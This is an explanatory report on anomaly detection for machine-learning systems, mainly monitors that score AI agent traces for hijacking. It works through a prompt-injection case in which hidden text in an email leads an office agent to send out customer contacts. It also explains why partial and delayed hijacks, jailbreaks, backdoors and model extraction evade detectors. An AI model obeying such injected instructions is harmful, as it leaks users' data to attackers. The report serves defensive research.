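# Anomaly detection for machine-learning systems and the false-positive problem when normal behaviour changes

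## What an anomaly detector is and what it watches in a machine-learning system

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ markedly from what is normal in some setting. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, factories to find failing machines, and computer-security teams to find intruders. It is useful in security because a program that has learned only what ordinary use of a system looks like can flag kinds of attack that were absent from the data and rules used to build it. The program will also flag harmless activity that is new.

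Administrators once detected anomalies by eye, noticing, for example, that the account of a colleague on holiday was busy. Dorothy Denning turned this habit into a general model in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her model assumes, as later detectors do, that malicious activity has characteristics that are absent from normal use. If that holds, a defender can find intrusions by looking for abnormal use, without needing a list of intrusions. The assumption is empirical, and it is false for any attack in which the attacker does only what ordinary users do.

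Denning also assumed only that attacks involve abnormal behaviour. Treating an alarm as a sign of attack requires the converse, that abnormal behaviour indicates an attack. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) includes both assumptions among the conditions for effective detection on computer networks. Attacks must deviate sufficiently from normal traffic, and any deviation must be evidence of a possible intrusion. The training data must also be free of attacks, and normal traffic must occupy a region with well-defined boundaries. How far these conditions hold varies between environments. Not every deviation is an attack, since people often do new things for good reasons.

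### From profile to alarm

A detector works in two phases. During training, it observes the system during a period its operators hope is free of attacks and builds a normal profile, which is a learned description of benign activity. During detection, it compares new activity with that profile.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that directs patients to hospital departments. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. In past normal sessions, this agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and only then calls the tools for particular departments. It sends someone with ankle pain and psychological discomfort to orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order. The detector learns these patterns from the past sessions and uses them as its profile of normal behaviour. It then flags a session in which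 the agent calls a department's tool before looking up any symptoms. It also flags a session in which the agent follows the usual order but sends a patient with a sore foot to ear, nose and throat.

That detector labels each observation normal or abnormal. Many others return an anomaly score, a number that grows as an observation departs further from the profile, and raise an alarm when the score is at or above a threshold. In a hypothetical example, an office assistant has ten sessions, each scored from 0 to 100, and the threshold is 60. Two of the sessions are hijacked, meaning an attacker has taken over what the agent does.

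| Session | What the agent did | Truth | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarised an inbox | Benign | 5 | No |
| 2 | Drafted a reply | Benign | 9 | No |
| 3 | Booked a meeting | Benign | 12 | No |
| 4 | Searched a shared folder | Benign | 18 | No |
| 5 | Forwarded an invoice | Benign | 22 | No |
| 6 | Compared two contracts | Benign | 31 | No |
| 7 | Renamed a batch of files | Benign | 40 | No |
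| 8 | Sent one contract to an attacker | Hijacked | 55 | No |
| 9 | Sent a year of tax records to an accountant | Benign | 72 | Yes |
| 10 | Sent the whole customer list to an attacker | Hijacked | 90 | Yes |

The alarm on session 9 is a false positive, an alarm raised on benign activity. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign observations that raise an alarm, here one in eight, or 12.5%. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here one in two, or 50%. Note that the two rates have different denominators: FPR counts only benign sessions and recall counts only attacks. (Half of the alarms are attacks, but that share, the precision, owes a great deal to attacks making up a fifth of this tiny sample.)

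Lowering the threshold to 50 makes the detector flag session 8 as well, which raises recall to 100% and leaves the FPR at 12.5%. Raising it to 80 removes the false positive, but recall is then 50%. No threshold flags both hijackings without also flagging the tax records, because session 9 scores higher than session 8.

Researchers often want a measure of the scores that does not depend on the threshold. They usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign observation. The two attacks and eight benign sessions in the table form 16 attack-benign pairs. Session 10, an attack, scores higher than all eight benign sessions, and session 8, the other attack, scores higher than seven of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Random scores would give 0.5 on average,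 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Even with an AUROC of 0.94, a detector can miss half of the attacks at a particular threshold.

### Signatures, profiles and specifications

Anomaly detection differs from two related methods in what people have to describe beforehand. Signature detection (also called misuse detection) works from descriptions of known attacks. Snort, an open-source tool, compares network packets with patterns such as a request to a Linux web server that contains the path of the system's password file. Specification-based detection works from hand-written descriptions of permitted actions and treats everything else as suspect. An anomaly detector also looks for departures from a norm, but it learns the norm from observed behaviour.

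Signature, specification-based and anomaly detectors can each catch something the other two miss. Suppose investigators have traced an attacker's mailbox and put its address on a list, and an office assistant then forwards an invoice to that address. A signature detector with the list catches it. A specification-based detector raises no alarm because the assistant is allowed to forward invoices, and an anomaly detector raises none because the assistant forwards invoices to new suppliers every day.

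An anomaly detector can catch attacks that other methods miss, such as an address sweep, in which an attacker sends packets to many addresses on a network to learn which ones are in use. *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) specifies how a network's gateway handles a packet. The gateway receives the packet from outside and relays it to a machine inside. If the relay does not happen, perhaps because the gateway cannot find the target machine, the specification allows the attempt to time out. A sweep causes many timeouts because it hits many addresses that do not exist, but none of them violates the specification. A signature detector also misses the sweep if nobody has written a signature for sweeps. An anomaly detector can catch it by detecting a sudden rise in timeouts compared with the rate during training.

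Sekar and colleagues added statistics of this sort to their specifications. On a standard set of test data from 1999, the combination found every attack within its scope, with an average of 5.5 false alarms a day. They acknowledge that other researchers had questioned how realistic the data were, so the false-alarm figure is weak evidence about a live network.

A written specification is useful when the detector has learned to treat forbidden behaviour as normal. Suppose a company forbids its assistant to open the payroll folder, but a faulty permission leaves the folder open, and sessions read from it throughout the weeks when the detector is learning. Payroll reads then become part of the normal profile. When a hijacked session reads the folder, the anomaly detector passes it and no signature matches, but the written rule catches it. Sekar and colleagues explain that specifications capture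 legitimate behaviour rather than previously seen behaviour. Specifications therefore also avoid the false alarms that anomaly detectors raise on behaviour that is legitimate but new. However, detailed specifications take work to write, and vague ones let attacks through.

Rimmer and colleagues report that commercial security products very rarely use anomaly detection alone, which is unsurprising given these complementary gaps. The boundaries can also blur within a single system. The hospital detector turns the regularities it learns into explicit rules, which look much like a specification. But the rules come from past sessions, so they don't cover a permitted procedure that none of those sessions contained.

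### Where a detector can watch

A machine-learning system has at least five places to put a detector, and each faces a different threat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks partly by whether they happen during training or deployment, and the places can conveniently be ordered the same way.

Anomaly detection can begin with the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the finished model errs in a way that suits the attacker. To look for this, a detector compares incoming examples with data the developer already trusts.

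Once the model is in use, attackers can manipulate it through its inputs. An adversarial example closely resembles an ordinary input but makes the model give the output the attacker wants. NIST mentions stop signs that vision systems classify as speed limit signs. The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass the restrictions developers built into the model. To catch either attack, the detector scores the image or prompt itself.

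An anomaly detector can also watch a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. This can help reveal a backdoor, which an attacker creates by training or altering a model so that it behaves well until its input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. A person inspecting the input may not find the trigger suspicious, but it may produce activations unlike those of clean inputs. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually does not have.

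In a query stream, the threat lies in the queries taken together. To extract a deployed model, an attacker sends it many queries, records the answers, and uses them to build a copy. Any one of the queries could have come from an honest customer. Rimmer and colleagues call this pattern a collective anomaly and give the example of password guessing, where a long run of failed logins is much stronger evidence of an attack than a single failure. Scoring each query separately would therefore be of little use, so a detector for model extraction has to profile what an account sends over hours or weeks.

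The last place a detector can watch is the agent trace, the recorded sequence of tool calls, arguments and results from one session of an AI agent. The threat here is agent hijacking, which NIST defines as an attack in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, causing it to take unintended, harmful actions. The data can be an email, a website or a code repository, and the attacker needs no access to the model or the user's account. Traces are comparatively easy to collect. Liu and colleagues record theirs at the gateway between the agent and its tools, without needing the agent's prompts or internal reasoning.

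How well a detector can identify an attack depends on which parts of the trace it reads. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers to separate benign sessions from attacked ones. Classifiers that received only metadata (the name of each tool, the length of its response, and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments) reached an AUROC of about 0.64 on tasks absent from training. With the text of the arguments and responses, a neural network reached 0.89, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975. The gap makes sense because the attacks mostly substituted a file path or falsified a response without changing the structure of the session.

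These figures have two limitations. The classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so the results concern the information in the traces, and a detector trained only on normal sessions could do considerably worse. The benign sessions also came from eight different language models while the attacks all targeted one, so some of the separation may reflect differences between models. Zavrak found and removed a similar distortion. When the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, the metadata classifier's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because it had memorised which tools went with which task.

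### A service with 100,000 sessions a day

The running example in this report is a company whose AI agents read email, search files and send messages for office workers. The service handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which attackers hijack 10 and the other 99,990 are benign. These numbers are invented, but they make attacks much rarer than in the usual test data, such as Zavrak's main dataset, which contains 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 benign ones. After each session ends, the company's detector reads the session's trace, gives it one anomaly score, and raises an alarm if the score reaches the threshold. An alarm can therefore start an investigation, but it comes too late to stop emails sent during the session.

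In one of the ten, a user might ask the agent to read the morning's supplier emails and list the unpaid invoices. The agent opens the inbox and reads the first message. The second message contains an instruction, in text too pale for a person to notice, to find the file of customer contacts and send it to an outside address. The agent searches for the file, reads the third message, sends the file, and then writes the list of unpaid invoices. The list is correct, so the user has no reason to complain. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes this pattern, in which a hijacked agent mixes malicious calls with legitimate ones while continuing the user's task.

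Now suppose that in another session the same morning, a user asks the agent to go through some emails and send the contact file to a marketing firm that the company has just hired. The agent calls the same tools, opens the same file, and writes to an outside address that appears in no earlier session. This time the user asked for the file to be sent, but a detector that receives only tool calls and results does not have that request, so it may well give both sessions the same score. With 9,999 benign sessions for every hijacked one, the benign sessions that resemble attacks can outnumber the attacks even if they are a small share of the total. The distribution of benign activity will also change after training, which is called normality shift. In a simple case, the company connects its agents to a new calendar tool next month, and thousands of harmless traces then contain calls that the profile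 lacks.

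## How deviation from normal is measured

A detector compares numbers, so its builders first have to choose numbers, called features, that describe an observation. For one session of the office assistant, the features could be the number of tool calls, the amount of text the agent read and the number of messages it sent. An embedding model can also produce features from text by converting a passage into a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings receive similar lists.

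The detector then needs a rule for comparing a new list of features with the lists from past benign activity. The four common rules are based on distance from the centre of the benign data, estimated density, reconstruction error, and the predicted probability of the next event.

### Distance from the centre

The simplest score is the distance between a new observation and the average benign one. Ordinary distance works badly here. One feature may run into the thousands while another rarely passes ten, and features often rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for both:

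D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new list of features and μ is the list of benign averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to deviations in directions where benign data vary a lot and more weight where they vary little. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between x and the average.

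Suppose benign sessions average 20 tool calls and 10,000 words read, with standard deviations of 5 calls and 2,000 words. The correlation is 0.8, since agents that make more calls usually read more. Write a for the number of calls above average and b for the thousands of words above average. The formula becomes:

D² = (4a² − 16ab + 25b²) / 36

One session makes 30 calls and reads 14,000 words, so a = 10, b = 4 and D² = 160/36, which gives a distance of about 2.1. Another makes 30 calls but reads only 6,000 words, so b = −4, D² = 40 and the distance is about 6.3. Both sessions are two standard deviations from the average on each feature, so a check on one feature at a time would rate them equally unusual. The second session's distance is three times as large because sessions with many calls seldom read so few words. The cause may be a hijacked agent using its calls to send files out, or a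 user who asked for thirty meeting invitations.

A single centre is a poor summary when benign activity comes in several kinds. Suppose half of all sessions are quick questions with about 20 calls and half are long reports with about 60. The average is 40 calls, so a session with exactly 40 calls would have a distance of zero from the centre, even though almost no session makes 40 calls.

### Estimated density

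A density score avoids this problem. The detector estimates a probability density p(x), which is high where benign observations are concentrated and low where they are sparse, and uses −log p(x) as the score. If each kind of session in the example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 calls, a session with 20 calls scores 3.0 and one with 40 calls scores 14.8, using natural logarithms. When the benign data form a single bell-shaped cluster, the density score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two methods rank observations identically.

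Real data seldom follow a distribution with a simple formula, so detectors estimate the density in other ways. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a new observation with the density around its nearest neighbours. This helps when some kinds of benign session are more varied than others. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reversibly transforms the data into a simple distribution whose density is easy to calculate. Both methods need plenty of data. With hundreds of features, almost every benign observation lies far from all the others, so the estimates become unreliable.

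### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its middle layer is usually narrower than the input, so it cannot simply copy. It has to find regularities in the training data and use them to compress and restore each observation. When a new observation breaks those regularities, the copy comes out wrong, and the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. The usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), where x is the input, y is the copy and d is the number of features:

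RMSE = √[((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²) / d]

If the input is (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) and the copy is (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), the differences are 0.4, −0.3 and 0, and the RMSE is √(0.25/3), or about 0.29.

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, used this idea to detect intrusions on cheap network routers. Their algorithm, KitNET, replaces one large autoencoder with many small ones, which need less computing power. For each packet it proceeds as follows:

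1. It computes 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines, such as the average packet size, over five time windows from a tenth of a second to about a minute.
2. It splits the statistics into small groups that rose and fall together during training, and passes each group to its own autoencoder.
3. It collects the RMSE of each autoencoder and passes the whole set of errors to a final autoencoder, which has learned what combination of errors is usual.
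4. It takes the RMSE of that final autoencoder as the anomaly score.

The time windows matter because a packet can be harmless in itself. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera whose video looks legitimate but whose packets suddenly arrive with irregular delays, which may mean someone is intercepting the stream. Some groups of statistics are always noisy, so a large error in one of those groups isn't cause for alarm, and this is why the final autoencoder is important.

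KitNET raises an alarm when the score reaches the largest score from training, multiplied by a sensitivity factor of at least 1. This rule is easy to apply, but because it depends on a single extreme value, one unusual packet during training can raise the threshold permanently.

### Surprise at the next event

Agents and computer programs produce events in an order that carries information. A sequence model reads the events so far and assigns a probability to every possible next event. The event that follows gets a score, often called its surprise, equal to −ln of its probability. Suppose the office assistant has just opened an inbox, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to reading a message and 0.001 to sending a file. Reading a message then scores 0.1 and sending a file scores 6.9.

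*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to system logs, the records that programs print as they run. It reduces each entry to a log key by removing the parts that vary, so "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes "Took * seconds to build instance". A recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier events, then learns from normal logs which keys tend to follow a given sequence. With a window of three keys, for example, it learns from the sequence 22, 5, 11, 9 that key 9 can follow keys 22, 5 and 11.

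Several different events may be normal at the same point in a log. After a program tries to connect to another machine, for example, the log may record either a connection or a wait. DeepLog therefore ranks the possible next events by probability and accepts any in the top g. If g is nine, it flags any event outside the top nine. A larger g produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

A cut-off by rank, unlike one by probability, accepts the same number of keys, g, after every sequence. With g set to nine, if only three keys ever follow a given sequence, six that have never appeared there still pass. Where thirty keys are equally likely, 21 of them raise an alarm although all thirty are normal. Du and colleagues suggest setting g to the largest number of branches in any of the program's workflows. That suits software with a fixed set of log messages better than an office assistant,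 which may do almost anything next.

Log events can also occur in a normal order but contain abnormal values. DeepLog therefore uses a second set of models to predict the numbers in each log entry, including the time since the previous entry. It compares each prediction error with the errors on held-out normal logs and flags the entry if its error is outside the expected range.

### From score to alarm

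A raw score has no fixed meaning. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.99 for one observation and 0.92 for another. The scores show which observation is more normal according to the model, but not how unusual either one is among benign observations.

A conformal p-value supplies that information. The operators hold back n benign observations from training, score them, and keep the results as calibration scores. A new observation with score s then receives:

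p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few benign observations score this high. The detector raises an alarm when p is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

The formula follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose the new observation is benign and exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 observations is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from highest to lowest. The numerator of p is this rank, because it counts the new score and all the scores above it. So p is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), and so on up to 1, and the chance that it is at or below any chosen level is at most that level. Ties only make p larger, so this bound still holds.

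Suppose n = 999 and four calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. Then p = 5/1000 = 0.005, and the detector raises an alarm at the 1% level. It raises an alarm at this level whenever nine or fewer calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, and a benign observation has a 10/1000, or 1%, chance of meeting that condition. The smallest possible p is 0.001, so a level stricter than 0.1% needs more than 999 calibration scores. If the office-assistant company wants no more than about ten false positives a day among its 99,990 benign sessions, it needs a level of 0.01% and at least 9,999 calibration sessions.

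If new benign data are exchangeable with the calibration data, the FPR is guaranteed to be at most the chosen level. *ConfHit*, a 2026 paper that adapts these p-values to the design of new molecules and other objects, also requires that the scoring function be trained independently of the calibration data. Neither condition restricts the kind of model that produces the scores. However, exchangeability fails once benign activity changes, such as when the company connects its agents to a new calendar tool.

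Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operators could have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that a company has only one such set, which may give an FPR above the intended level. With 999 independent calibration scores and a level of 1%, the true FPR will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values, whose guarantee holds for the company's own set with a chosen probability, but the detector may then miss more outliers.

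A company also has to be careful when it pools p-values, for example to test whether anything unusual happened on a given day. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, assumes that they are independent, but the day's sessions share one calibration set, so an unlucky set pushes their p-values in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that when there are three new observations for each calibration score, a pooled test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. By the same formula, a company that pooled 100,000 sessions against 999 calibration scores would get a false alarm on about 43% of days without an attack.

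The guarantee does not cover recall. A detector that assigned scores at random would also satisfy it, and at the 1% level would catch only about 1% of attacks.

### Inputs, activations and query streams

A detector can score each request to a language model before the model answers it. Bai and colleagues (2022) used outlier detection to reject harmful or unusual requests, with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance as the score. This kind of filter measures how far a request is from ordinary requests. It would not help with the supplier email in the running example, because the user's request there is ordinary, so the company would have to score the emails as well.

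Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried Bai's variant of the Mahalanobis distance on activations and found that the plain version worked better. They fine-tuned two open models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors had to recognise from the activations when a model was following the faulty rule. To do this, they computed the mean and covariance of each layer's activations on trusted examples and measured how far new activations lay from that distribution. They also tried the local outlier factor and a normalizing flow, but no detector worked across all models and tasks.

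The trusted examples in this experiment were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test contained hard questions with other names. Normal therefore meant correct answers to easy questions, so even a correct answer to a hard question deviated somewhat from normal. In an extreme case, a science quiz, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so a detector could hardly learn from the data which differences mattered.

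*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) is an early detector for query streams, designed to stop people from copying image classifiers. For each new image a client sends, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary clients. Attackers of the time often made new queries by altering old ones by a fixed amount, which produced spikes at particular distances. Once a client has sent about 100 queries, PRADA discards extreme distances and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic for the rest. The statistic is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

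PRADA assumes that the distances between benign inputs follow a bell curve, which is not true of all benign data. Juuti and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that photographs each road sign repeatedly as it approaches. Pictures of the same sign are close together and pictures of different signs are far apart, so the distances do not follow a bell curve. To avoid false positives on traffic signs, they had to lower the threshold from the 0.96 that worked for handwritten digits to 0.87, and PRADA then missed one of the four attacks. PRADA is now mainly of historical interest. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that it is unsuitable for later attacks such as KnockoffNets, which can query a model with ordinary images from an unrelated collection.

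### Agent traces

Recent detectors for AI agents adapt the same scores to sequences of tool calls. The detector that Liu and colleagues built for the hospital agent instead returns a pass or a fail. It works out from past sessions which tools come before which, and uses this order to cut each session into short units. A visit to orthopaedics and a visit to psychiatry become two units, so their order no longer matters. A language model then summarises the units that use the same tools into a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new session fails if it contains an unfamiliar unit or one whose contents break the rule.

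Without a numerical score, operators have no threshold to adjust when false positives become too frequent. They can change the language model instead. The published precision, recall and accuracy on the hospital task imply that the detector flagged about 3% of benign sessions with DeepSeek-V3 and about 8% with GPT-OSS-120B.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures deviation as distance. It turns each session into a graph whose nodes are the agents' steps and whose links show when one step followed another, called on it or supplied it with data. One neural network summarises the steps, and another summarises their connections. Training brings each benign graph close to harmless variations of itself, such as one with two independent steps swapped. It also pushes the graph away from copies with one deliberate fault, such as a step that takes its data from an unexpected source.

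The resulting benign graphs form many clusters, so Skynet keeps 150 centres and scores a new session by its squared distance to the nearest one. When Zhang and colleagues used one centre instead of 150, recall fell by about a third while the FPR stayed similar. The example of quick questions and long reports illustrated this weakness of a single average.

Skynet sets its threshold at a high quantile of the scores of benign training sessions, aiming for a false-positive rate below 1%. The conformal guarantee does not cover this choice, because models tend to give lower scores to data they were trained on than to new data. Skynet flagged five of 562 held-out benign sessions (0.89%), but with so few false positives, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. The held-out sessions came from the same three simulated environments as the training data, so the test did not measure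 the false-positive rate when normal behaviour changes.

Both of these detectors work from records of what the agent did. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) also uses the user's request. One part of its network condenses the request into 128 numbers, and another does the same for the agent's steps, read in order. Training moves the numbers for each request closer to those for its own steps and further from those for the steps of other requests. The network also learns to reconstruct the sequence of steps, as an autoencoder does. It can therefore flag both a sensible plan that does not fit the request and a plan that makes no sense.

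In principle, the request is the information needed to separate the two sessions in which the office assistant sends out the contact file.

Advani first tried a simpler method, which averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a session and looked for outliers among the averages. It performed poorly because one bad step barely changes the average of many good ones. Reading the steps in order helped, but long sessions remained difficult. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 0.96 on sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten. A fixed list of 128 numbers represents a long session less completely, so the reconstruction error rises even when every step is valid. Long but harmless tasks are therefore more likely to cause false positives.

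### Where known attacks enter the design

Han and colleagues use the term zero-positive learning for training on normal data alone, with no examples of attacks. Strictly speaking, only detectors built this way are anomaly detectors. The distinction matters because a detector trained on known attacks may succeed in a test because the test attacks resemble them. Known attacks can also influence a detector trained only on normal data, if its builders use them to choose the score or the threshold.

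| Detector | Data behind the normal profile | Rule for an alarm | Use of known or simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KitNET (Mirsky and colleagues) | Traffic from a period assumed to be clean | Largest training score times a factor | None |
| DeepLog (Du and colleagues) | Normal log entries | Next event outside the top g | None |
| Activation distance (Johnston and colleagues) | Trusted easy questions | None set; AUROC only | None |
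| TraceAegis (Liu and colleagues) | Past normal sessions | Any broken rule | None in learning the rules |
| PRADA (Juuti and colleagues) | Benign queries | Threshold set on benign queries | Choice of statistical test |
| Skynet (Zhang and colleagues) | Benign sessions | Quantile of benign training scores | Design of the faulty copies |
| Trajectory Guard (Advani) | Valid plans | Threshold with the best F1 | Choice of threshold |

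The last three are borderline cases. Juuti and colleagues chose the Shapiro-Wilk test over two alternatives because it separated benign queries from attack queries most clearly. Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet without any real attacks, but they designed the faulty copies around rules that known attacks tend to break. Prompt injection, for instance, often makes an agent act outside its role or rely on an unexpected source. For Trajectory Guard, Advani had GPT-5 insert bad steps into valid plans and picked the threshold that best separated the altered plans from the valid ones. Simulated faults like these help a detector less than labelled attacks do, and an attack unlike any of them may still score low.

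Other detectors of agent attacks are plainly classifiers, like those that Zavrak trained. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) lists anomaly detection among its keywords, but its detector was also trained on labelled attacks. Each step in the training sessions had one of four labels: benign, the point where an injected instruction arrived, hijacked, or an injection that the agent resisted. The detector also checks whether the agent is writing to someone outside the user's known contacts. It flagged 2.9% of the benign test sessions that were designed to look suspicious, and none of the 218 in which the agent had resisted an attack. These results are useful to a company that expects similar injections, but they are evidence about a classifier and the examples it was given.

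## Whether unseen attacks look abnormal

An anomaly detector can catch an attack that nobody has described only if the attack looks unusual and harmless activity seldom looks just as unusual. Written out in full, the argument for relying on such a detector has five premises:

1. The attack alters something the detector measures.
2. The altered measurement is rare under the normal profile.
3. Benign activity seldom produces equally rare measurements.
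4. The profile still describes benign activity.
5. Alarms arrive at a rate reviewers can check.

If all five premises hold, reviewers who work through the alarms will find kinds of attacks they have never seen before. Recall depends on premises 1 and 2. Premises 3 and 4 keep the false-positive rate low, both at first and after benign activity changes. Premise 5 concerns the reviewers.

Premises 2 and 3 sound alike, but one can be true without the other. Any particular outside address may appear in only one in a hundred thousand of the office assistant's sessions, so a session that sends a file there is rare. But if users often deal with new suppliers, sessions that write to some address not seen in any earlier session may be common, perhaps one in twenty.

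### Sommer and Paxson's objection

By 2010, researchers had spent more than twenty years on anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations used the ones that relied on machine learning. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that finding attacks differs from the tasks machine learning does well, because learning programs are much better at finding what resembles past examples than what doesn't.

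A spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and ordinary mail, and sorts a new message by which collection it resembles more. An anomaly detector has examples of only normal behaviour and must treat anything unlike them as abnormal. That is safe only in a closed world, where the examples cover every normal case. In an office, people keep starting projects and hiring new firms, so normal behaviour keeps appearing that the examples don't cover.

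Sommer and Paxson make a similar comparison with an online shop. The shop can recommend products by finding items that customers often buy together. It would have far more trouble finding products that do not belong together, because most pairs of products have no buyer in common. If a pair is missing from the records, that is therefore only weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

They call their other main difficulty the semantic gap. A detector reports that some activity differs from its profile, but the person reading the alarm needs to know whether it is an attack and what to do about it. Even perfect detection of unusual sessions wouldn't close this gap, because the answer depends on facts that the measurements don't include, such as what the organisation permits and who asked for the action. For example, heavy file sharing might break the rules at a bank but be ordinary coursework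 at a university.

The point about resemblance casts doubt on premise 2, since a detector may not recognise a new attack as unusual. The semantic gap casts doubt on premise 3. Both points are based on experience with networks and comparisons with other uses of machine learning, so they aren't conclusive for AI agents, whose traces contain much richer data than network packets.

### Attacks that leave the measurements unchanged

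Premise 1 says that the attack alters something the detector measures. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, give the mathematical limit on what a detector can do when this is false or nearly false. Let P_B be the distribution of the detector's observations when activity is benign, and P_A their distribution under attack. If half of all cases are attacks, no detector can be more accurate than this:

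best accuracy = ½ [1 + TV(P_A, P_B)]

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of observations. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

The total variation distance between attack and benign observations also limits recall, however rare attacks are. A detector raises alarms on some set of observations. Its recall is the probability that an observation from an attack falls in that set, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the same probability for a benign observation, so recall can exceed the FPR by at most the distance. If the distance is 0.2 and the FPR is 1%, no detector can have recall above 21%.

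The distance depends on what the detector observes, so a defender can sometimes increase it by collecting more data, such as the user's request in the contact-file example.

A hijacked agent that uses only its usual tools is a hard test of whether unseen attacks look abnormal. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 artificial sessions in five areas of work. Within each area, benign and attacked sessions used the same fixed set of tools. In a full hijack, the agent serves the attacker from the moment it acts on the injected instruction until the session ends. In a partial hijack, it takes one or two steps for the attacker and then returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, it continues normally for a while, takes one malicious step, and then resumes normal behaviour.

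A simple classifier using surface features of these sessions found 88.0% of the full hijacks, but only 23.1% of the delayed ones and 8.2% of the partial ones. The classifier was trained on labelled attacks, so an anomaly detector using the same features would probably do no better.

These attacks do leave traces elsewhere. Zavrak's classifiers improved greatly when they were given the text of arguments and responses. DriftNet, Pinjari and Saint-Germain's classifier, which processes a session's steps in order, missed only 12 attacks in a test of 1,722 sessions, and 11 of those were partial or delayed hijacks. It gave all but one of the missed attacks a probability below 0.12, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them. In nine of the 12, the tool result that supposedly carried the injected instruction contained no readable instruction.

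Premise 1 can therefore hold for an agent limited to its usual tools, if the detector checks the content and order of the agent's steps. Premise 2 is then harder to satisfy, because each step of a partial hijack may be ordinary on its own.

### Features borrowed from another task

Many detectors take their features from a neural network trained for some other purpose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a mistake in principle for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Some detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure a classifier is about its label. According to the paper, neither measurement shows whether the input came from a new distribution.

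In one experiment, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can easily learn to tell dogs from cats, but this one's training did not require it.

Li and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors in four models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They gave a linear classifier the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector would not have the novel ones in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the difficult collections, so the features lacked some of the information needed to tell them apart.

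Irrelevant features caused further errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions most useful for detecting a given collection of novel images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others, so operators would need to know what kind of novelty to expect before they could choose well.

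A company that scores agent sessions with a ready-made embedding model has the same problem. The model may give similar numbers to two emails about an invoice, even if one goes to the supplier and the other to a thief. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these detectors sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests, but argue that nothing in the training ensures it. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the mismatch.

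### Rarity depends on the description

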